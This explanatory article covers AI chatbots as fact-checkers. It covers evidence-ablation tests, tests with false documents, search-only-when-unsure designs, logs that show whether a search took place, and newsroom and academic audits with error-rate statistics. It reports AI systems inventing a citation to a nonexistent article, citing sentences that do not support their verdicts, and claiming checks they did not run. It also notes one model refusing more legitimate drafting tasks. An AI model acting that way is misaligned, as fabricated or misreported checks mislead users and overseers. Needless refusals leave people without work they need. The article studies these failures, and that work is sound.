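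The bias is dangerous in a source check because it can produce a correct verdict with a false citation. Suppose the claim is "Obama was born in Honolulu" and the only passage describes his teaching in Chicago. A model that learned his birthplace in training may mark the claim as supported by that passage. The claim is true in this case, but the same system will make this error when what it learned is wrong or out of date. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is supposed to answer from a company rulebook but might give employees a rule it learned from some other text.

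Their models date from 2023 or earlier. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem by removing evidence. The model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences, gives a verdict and cites sentences as its evidence. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again, for several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once it is gone.

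One small Llama model accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which one sentence in the evidence supported. After researchers removed that sentence, the model still accepted the claim and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

Their measure of immediate sensitivity compares accuracy before and after the first deletion:

sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

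Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 90 percent of claims when it has the evidence and on 72 percent when the sentences it cited are removed. Its sensitivity is 1 − 72/90, or 0.2. An ordinary accuracy test would score the model at 90 percent without showing how little its verdicts depend on the cited sentences. Deng and colleagues conclude that the off-the-shelf models they tested rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence they receive.

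A verdict can correctly stay the same after the first deletion, because the remaining sentences may also support the claim. The standard datasets mark enough evidence to settle each claim, but not all the evidence available. Each further deletion makes it less likely that the remaining sentences explain the unchanged verdict.

Training can reduce the problem. Deng and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and rewarded them for answering "not enough information" in the second case. They report that the verdicts then depended more on the evidence, with no loss of fact-checking performance.

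### Testing a system with a false document

Anyone can run a version of these experiments on a chatbot that accepts documents. The user supplies a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, then checks which of the two the chatbot's verdict matches.

1. With search off and no document, ask a set of factual questions several times in fresh conversations. Keep the questions that the chatbot always answers correctly.
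2. For each question, write a short, plausible document with a wrong answer, and another on the same subject that does not answer the question.
3. In a fresh conversation, supply one document and ask what it gives as the answer.
4. In another, supply the same document and ask whether the correct answer is true.
5. Record the answer and whether the chatbot points out the conflict.

The first step separates cases where a model changes an answer it could already give from cases where it had no answer. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent events, uses the same step and sorts the questions into known and unknown for each model.

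The wording of the later questions matters just as much. The prompts in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tell the model to use both the supplied information and its internal knowledge, so an answer that sticks to internal knowledge does not violate the instruction. There is a single right answer only when the question asks what the document contains.

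| Document | Question | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Chicago | Where was Obama born, according to this document? | Chicago | The answer is grounded |
| Gives Chicago | The same | Honolulu | Memory has replaced the document |
| Covers only his teaching | The same | The document does not give his birthplace | The answer is grounded |
| Covers only his teaching | The same | Honolulu | Memory has filled a gap, as in attestation bias |
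| Gives Chicago | Is it true that Obama was born in Honolulu? | Yes, although this document gives Chicago | The model has noticed the conflict and disclosed it |

Obama's birthplace is too well known to be a good choice for the whole test. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used specialist questions in health, economics and psychology. They kept 86 questions that all five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, another language model then wrote a persuasive document arguing for the most plausible wrong answer.

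On multiple-choice versions of these questions, the models usually switched to the document's wrong answer. They did so less often on FaithEval, an older test whose documents are obviously absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their original answers more often than Gemini and the two open models. Only about a third of all replies mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most and prompted the fewest warnings.

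Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. That doesn't prove mentioning it helped, since a model may do both when its memory of the fact is strong.

When the same documents came with realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, Claude Sonnet 5 declined more of the high-stakes tasks than the other models, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. A corrected leaflet is more useful than a refusal to someone who needs the leaflet, provided that the model's memory is right.

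These results may not contradict the work on attestation bias, because the experiments used different kinds of passage. McKenna and colleagues and Deng and colleagues found that models relied on memory over the passage, but their passages left the question open. Luo and colleagues found that models usually followed the passage, which in their experiment explicitly gave a wrong answer. A model could well answer from memory when the passage leaves the question open, yet accept an answer that the passage states explicitly. The models also differed in age and size, so a proper comparison would give the same models both kinds of passage.

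When a model checks a claim against outside sources, it can cite pages that don't support the claim, or abandon a correct answer because a single bad page contradicts it.

This is also why a verdict that follows the document shows groundedness, not truth. The same behaviour that repeats a false birthplace would correct an outdated answer if the document were a genuine report of recent news. The test can't distinguish a system that follows only good documents from one that follows any document. To tell them apart, a tester has to mix true and false documents, leave search on, and count how often the system answers correctly with each kind.

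### Checking from memory, or searching only when unsure

Searches take time and can return poor results, so some researchers have tried to check claims without them. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, compared 18 methods on nine sets of claims. Their own method, INTRA, trains a probe on each of a model's middle layers and combines the probes' scores to estimate whether a claim is true. These are the average AUROC scores for separating true claims from false ones.

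| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, no search | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| INTRA, no search | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Ask the model, with five search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

INTRA matched search on Llama in about a twentieth of the computing time, but did not match it on the other two models. On average, it achieved roughly a quarter of the improvement that search gives over simply asking the model. That trade-off may be reasonable for screening millions of claims, with a slower check for the doubtful ones, but it is a poor one for a single medical question.

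GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 0.840 without search, higher than any of the small models scored with search. A large model can evidently judge many of these claims from memory. But the main comparison does not include GPT-4.1 with search, so it doesn't show whether search would help a large model too. Stored knowledge also misses recent events, and a probe may have learned the model's opinion instead of the truth, as Lu found with simpler probes.

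The design by Wang and colleagues keeps the search but uses it selectively. It measures two things before deciding. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" as its verdict:

certainty = |p(true) − p(false)|

(If the two most probable tokens both stand for the same verdict, certainty is set at 1.)

For consistency, the model writes explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and others on the assumption that it is false. A second model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other:

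consistency = 1 − average contradiction

One example is the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model has learned enough about the subject, it will mention Canberra whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false, so its explanations will agree. Otherwise, it will generate support for whichever assumption it was given. The system then selects one of four actions.

| | Consistent explanations | Inconsistent explanations |
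|---|---|---|
| Certain | Give the verdict without searching | Search for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| Uncertain | Work out what information is missing, then search for it | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

Wang and colleagues compared this method with SAFE and with FIRE, which decides whether to search based on the confidence the model states in words. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On false claims that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o scored 0.76 with the new method, 0.68 with SAFE and 0.66 with FIRE. The largest gain was on false claims in another dataset, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.23 with FIRE and 0.66 with the new method.

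Other scores fell, with Mistral-7B dropping from 0.57 to 0.53 on false scientific claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.73 to 0.70 on false claims that need several steps. The evidence on how to search is also inconsistent. For scientific claims that are uncertain but consistent, the paper's text reports that repeated searching works better, but its own table shows better results for targeted search.

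The new confidence measure was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. With a gap that large, confidence is still a weak reason for not looking something up.

A system that searches only when the model is unsure could miss a false claim such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." A model that strongly links Obama with Chicago might give "true" a high probability and produce matching explanations about his Chicago roots. The system would then approve the claim without a search. Cheang and colleagues found that token probabilities in Llama were no better than chance at separating such errors from right answers. The system therefore skips the search for the errors that most need outside evidence. A developer could limit the damage by always searching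 for claims that might have changed recently or that would do harm if wrong, however confident the model is.

### Saying that a check took place

A chatbot may say it checked a claim or cite a source, but neither proves that it searched. ChatGPT appeared to have checked a source when it cited a Washington Post article against Jonathan Turley, but the article did not exist, so no program can have opened it. The Llama model in the Queen example also appeared to have checked a source, but the sentence it cited, though real, did not support its verdict.

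The records that settle the matter come from the software around the model:

- The log of tool calls contains each query, the time and whether the search succeeded. If there is no call before the answer, the system did not search.
- The log of results contains the addresses and the text that came back. An empty result, as with 114 of the claims in the study by Yao and colleagues, means that there was nothing to compare the claim with.
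- The full prompt shows which passages the system actually gave to the model. A search may find a good page that the system then cuts for length.
- The saved drafts show whether the answer changed after a failed check.

The model's written reasoning is not one of these records, because the model generates it too. Luo and colleagues found that reasoning and answers often diverged. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict with the document more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so users sometimes didn't see the warning. Claude mentioned it more often in its answers. A line in the reasoning such as "let me search for this" is evidence of a search only if a tool call follows it.

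To find out whether the verdict depended on the page, a tester has to remove the cited passage and ask again, as Deng and colleagues did, because even complete logs can't show this.

Ordinary users rarely have access to the logs, but they can open the cited pages. Citation coverage, the share of sentences that carry a citation, is easy to confuse with citation support, the share of cited sentences that the cited page backs up. A chatbot can put a link after every sentence even when many of the linked pages don't support its claims.

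Min and colleagues found in 2023 that the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was accurate. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0 percent of the sentences supported by Wikipedia had citations, as did 37.6 percent of the unsupported ones. The product has changed a lot since then, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the current version. The study also checked sentences against Wikipedia, not the pages PerplexityAI cited, so the figures don't measure how often those pages supported the sentences.

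A reader can measure support for a current chatbot in about an hour by asking it the kind of questions that matter to them, picking 30 cited sentences at random, and checking whether each cited page has a passage that states the same thing. A page that only covers the same subject doesn't count. If 24 of the 30 sentences pass, support is 80 percent, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 90 percent. It also helps to record how each sentence failed, because a link that doesn't open may only mean that the page has moved, whereas a page that never mentions the claim means that the judging step failed or never ran.

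## Auditing chatbots' verdicts on real claims

Auditors put questions to a finished chatbot and compare its answers with a key prepared by people. The chatbot's memory, training and search tools all affect those answers, as they do for a user. An audit can therefore show how often a chatbot is wrong, but it rarely shows which part of the system caused an error.

### Before and after a fact-check appears

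If auditors take claims from published fact-checks, a chatbot with search may find the article and repeat its verdict. Full Fact avoided this problem in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, then again afterwards.

In the first five months, the reporters identified 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro classified real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over his priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then added a false claim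 about King Charles and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Some answers improved after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to reject AI-generated images of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still gave wrong answers. Grok also withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

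A chatbot that finds the article and changes its answer has carried out a source check, but the evidence in the article exists because a reporter traced the picture or telephoned the council. Before the article was published, the chatbot could search the rest of the web and still got the claim wrong. For these claims, it needed a human check to get the answer right. This matters most in breaking news, when people have many questions and fact-checkers have published little. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar dependence in a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated.

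A corrected answer that doesn't cite the fact-check is weaker evidence of this dependence, because chatbots often answer the same question differently. If a model gets a claim wrong in half of its attempts, about half of its wrong first answers will be followed by a right one even if nobody publishes anything in between. Other news outlets may also have covered the claim by then.

Full Fact's account of its method does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the figure of 39. Thirty-nine errors would be 19.5 percent of 200 answers but about 2 percent of 2,000. The rate would also depend on whether three models that fail on the same picture count as one error or three.

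Two of the companies objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection for software developers. Google said this gave access to out-of-date models in a way that most people never use. Google tried the same claims on the Gemini website and reported that the chatbot consistently debunked them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles about the claims were probably already online, so the results can't show how the website would have answered earlier.

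OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. This is a fair objection to using the errors to judge how well ChatGPT examines pictures, but a weaker defence of the answers, because a chatbot that can't open a picture should say so instead of declaring it real.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a separate benchmark, does have a fixed set of questions. For ten weeks, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers by five criteria:

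- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a correct account of the evidence
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness, which includes recognising that information may be out of date
- consistency between days and between wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on questions that matter to democracy

The chatbots gave accurate answers to many of the questions. None repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. The failures mostly concerned facts that had changed or that differ from place to place. Several models, for example, gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK.

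*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of outdated answers. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as UK prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

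One of Gemini's errors came from a calculation. To find out how many people had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. Both original numbers could have had sound citations, so a reader who checked only the sources would have missed the mistake.

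Some chatbots changed their answers from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football tournament, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Testing such a model once would not have shown that its answers varied. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. He wants them to check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

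### What the headline percentages count

Larger audits have found high rates of "problematic" answers, but a problematic answer is not always false. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest. For the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

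The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Missing, misleading or incorrect attributions were the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers. Major accuracy issues, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20 percent. So at most 44 percent of the answers with a significant issue (20 of 45) had a major accuracy issue. The rest had other faults, and a badly attributed answer can still be true.

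Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35 percent ((4 × 45 − 76)/3 = 34.7). The assistants showed signs of progress on questions about BBC news, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 percent in the EBU's, according to ASIS International, a security association. EBU (2025) said it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether newer products have kept improving.

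Health audits use stricter definitions because a misleading answer can do harm even if each sentence is accurate. An audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026 put 50 questions to each of five chatbots and rated 49.6 percent of the 250 answers problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines problematic answers as those that could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm. About 30 percent of all answers were somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic.

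The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* gives examples. "Do vitamin D supplements prevent cancer?" can be answered "no", but "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" assumes that such therapies exist. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

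The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial questions may have drawn more problematic answers than ordinary use would. They collected the answers in February 2025 from models that the developers have since replaced. The audit is therefore poor evidence of how much chatbot medical advice is bad today, though it is good evidence of how leading questions affected chatbots in early 2025. BMJ Group's release says 58 percent of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but LBC reports the same figure for problematic answers of any grade, which fits better with the 52 percent for ChatGPT and 50 percent for Meta AI.

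The company Forum AI audited chatbots' answers about the news using a measure closer to accuracy. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30 percent of answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* adds that the audit used more than 3,100 questions and that Forum AI's own AI model graded the answers. Anthropic replied that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

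Counting answers with at least one error penalises long answers. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's statements are wrong. An answer with five statements then contains an error 9.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), and an answer with 25 statements contains one 39.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁵). Differences in length could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between ChatGPT and Grok, even if their statements were equally accurate. An auditor would also have to count errors per statement to find out whether that happened.

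The most favourable of the recent audits tested chatbots on new propaganda. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

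In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time on average. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot pointed out that the premise was false. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search results, but they still challenged the false stories most of the time.

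This comparison adds practical information that error rates alone don't provide, because a user who doesn't ask a chatbot will usually search the web. All 30 stories were false, so it doesn't show whether chatbots recognise true ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) has the same limitation. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time.

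| Audit | Share of answers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | 45% | A significant issue of any kind |
| EBU | 20% | A major accuracy issue |
| BMJ Group | 49.6% | Advice that could plausibly lead to ineffective treatment or harm |
| Forum AI | About 30% | At least one factual error |
| Forum AI, elections only | 90% | A failure of accuracy, balance or choice of sources |
| NewsGuard | More than 28% | Repeating a false claim |
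| NPR | About 25% | Not debunking a false story |

Nearly 36 percent of answers to Forum AI's election questions contained a factual error, so most of the failures counted in the 90 percent figure must have involved only balance or sources.

### Grok as a fact-checker on X

On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. Between February and September 2025, users sent about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity's bot, according to Renault, Mosleh and Rand in *@Grok Is This True?*. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

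The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

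In the later figures, Grok agreed with a professional almost as often as another professional would. Its 57.9 percent agreement rate is therefore a much better result than being wrong 42 percent of the time, but it doesn't show that Grok is as good as a panel. When three fact-checkers split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, while anyone who sides with the majority agrees with two of the three people. A bot that always found the majority view would therefore agree with the fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other.

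The 100-post comparison also included versions of Grok accessed through the API. These agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In Full Fact's trial, the companies complained that the API made their products look worse than they are, but Grok did better through the API than on X. An auditor therefore can't assume that an API test is biased in a particular direction.

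Wack and Warren studied a 10 percent sample of verification requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true, so it evidently doesn't just reject or approve whatever a user doubts. The researchers also had Perplexity's search-based model judge a sample of the same posts. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. These figures add up to 164 percent, whereas they would add up to about 100 if Perplexity's judgements were unrelated to Grok's. Both systems were therefore responding to something about the posts, though they could share errors if they rely on the same web pages.

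Readers often can't tell what Grok based its verdict on. Only 30.4 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 percent offered no evidence. Grok may have run a search for any of these answers, but about 70 percent of them gave readers no specific source to check.

Grok's fact-checking in wartime has been uneven. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found conflicting verifications. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war Grok again failed to identify some manipulated material but answered accurately in other cases, sometimes citing professional fact-checkers. Indicator, a publication about online deception, advises against trusting Grok on a single question about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but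 says Grok's verdicts may be "more right than wrong at scale".

X also has Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and other users rate them. It covers far fewer of the posts that people ask about. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4 percent had no note and 3.3 percent had one on display. Many of the questioned posts may have been true, and X does not display notes that confirm a post, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them.

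Grok could eventually reduce the supply of human checks it draws on. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok was added to X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. A projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes, and Indicator thinks the programme was already in gentle decline.

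### How verdicts affect readers

Whether an AI verdict helps depends on what readers do with it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which the model correctly identified 90 percent of the false political headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did improve it. Readers believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them.

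The second effect shows a risk in having chatbots admit ignorance. "I can't verify this" is the honest answer when the evidence is missing, but when a chatbot expressed doubt about a false headline, some readers evidently took that as a reason to believe it. A chatbot could reduce the risk by explaining what it looked for and didn't find, although the experiment did not test this.

Renault and colleagues got a better result with newer systems. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had produced the fact-checks, reactions to Grok's split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

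These results can both hold, because the average effect of a verdict depends on how often it is right. As a simple illustration, suppose a verdict moves readers' belief by d points towards whatever it claims, and the verdict is right with probability p. The average movement towards the truth is:

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If a chatbot's verdicts shift beliefs by 10 points and are right on 80% of claims, beliefs move 6 points towards the truth on average. On the fifth of claims where the verdict is wrong, they move 10 points away from it. A chatbot can therefore make the public better informed overall and still do harm when it gives a false verdict.

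Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from the bot's first months. Its replies typically reached small audiences, so few people other than the person who asked may see a verdict. About 77 percent of the users called on Grok only once, and 17.8 percent of the prompts asked it to verify something.

### How to run an audit

The studies above suggest a design that a newsroom, a library or a patient user could follow.

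1. Collect fresh claims, before anyone has published a fact-check. Include true ones. Only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of those by Snopes, another fact-checking site, rate a claim true or mostly true, according to figures that Wack and Warren cite, so a set taken from published fact-checks will reward a chatbot for being suspicious. A real photograph of a fire makes a good partner for a fake one.
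2. Write the answer key without looking at the chatbots' answers. In breaking news the evidence may arrive days later, so save the answers first and mark them once the facts are clear.
3. Ask a neutral question. "Who damaged the monastery?" and "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" test different skills, so report the results of leading questions separately.
4. Use the product that people use, with its default settings, and record the date, the country and the model's name if the product shows it. Supply the picture itself when the claim is about a picture.
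5. Ask each question several times in fresh conversations, once with search on and once with it off in each round.
6. Remove the chatbots' names and have two people grade each answer independently. Grade the links separately, because a page of citations may make a wrong answer look better.
7. Count wrong answers, abstentions, refusals and technical failures in separate columns.

Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. They agreed on 84 percent of the answers, and on 99 percent of those that both had marked true or false. Almost all the disagreement was about what counts as "mixed", so grading instructions need examples of that category. A language model grading in the same test agreed with each person 74 percent of the time, so when a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions.

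Running every question with and without search, both before and after a fact-check appears, helps to separate the causes of a correct answer.

| | Before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | What the model remembers | Should stay about the same unless the developer changes the model |
| Search on | Whether the system can find and use other evidence | Whether it can also find and use the fact-check |

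Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 85 percent with search on, and from 50 to 53 percent with search off. The second change measures ordinary variation and any update to the model, so the new material on the web accounts for about 22 points:

(85 − 60) − (53 − 50) = 22

Some of this gain may come from other news reports. A tester who controls the search tool can measure the fact-check's own effect by removing that article from the results and asking again, as Deng and colleagues did with cited sentences.

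Audit results are harder to misread when abstentions are reported separately from right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, says it doesn't know 25 times and refuses five times. Its error rate is 10 percent of all questions but 14.3 percent of the questions it answered (10 of 70). Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a 2024 audit using election questions, found that Gemini often refrained from answering. Counting those replies as errors would have treated caution as inaccuracy, and dropping them would have hidden how often Gemini gave no answer. The Open Data Institute measures abstention separately from factuality in its test of 11 models on questions about British public services.

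### How much 100 answers can show

A well-run audit still examines only a sample of the questions that people might ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. The best estimate of its error rate is 10 percent, but a chatbot with a somewhat lower or higher rate could easily produce the same result. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

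Here p is the observed share of errors, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the interval is 0.115 ± 0.060, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the interval narrows to about 8.3 to 12.0 percent.

Chance affects the results of small audits more. If a chatbot debunked 23 of 30 false stories, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88 percent. An audit of that size can show that a chatbot usually debunks such stories, but it can't reliably rank chatbots that score a few points apart.

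Repeating questions adds less information than the number of answers suggests. Asking each of 20 questions five times produces 100 answers, but if a chatbot always repeats itself, the auditor has still learned only about 20 questions. If it gets two of the 20 wrong, the confidence interval for its error rate is roughly 3 to 30 percent. Full Fact's benchmark would yield about 7,700 answers if all five chatbots answered all 22 questions on 70 days. That is enough to measure how much answers vary from day to day, but 22 questions is still a small sample for judging how chatbots handle British public life in general.

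To compare two chatbots, an auditor should give both the same questions and look at those that only one gets wrong. Suppose chatbot A makes 10 errors in 100 answers and chatbot B makes 18. If each had answered a different set of 100 questions, two equally good chatbots would show a gap at least this large about 10 percent of the time. Now suppose they answered the same questions and both got eight wrong, so that A failed alone on two and B failed alone on ten. Two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4 percent of the time, so the same error counts give clearer evidence that A is better.

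These intervals cover only sampling error. They don't account for mistakes in the answer key or for differences between the audit's questions and the ones people ask. An audit of adversarial medical questions could have a very narrow interval and still give a misleading picture of everyday use.
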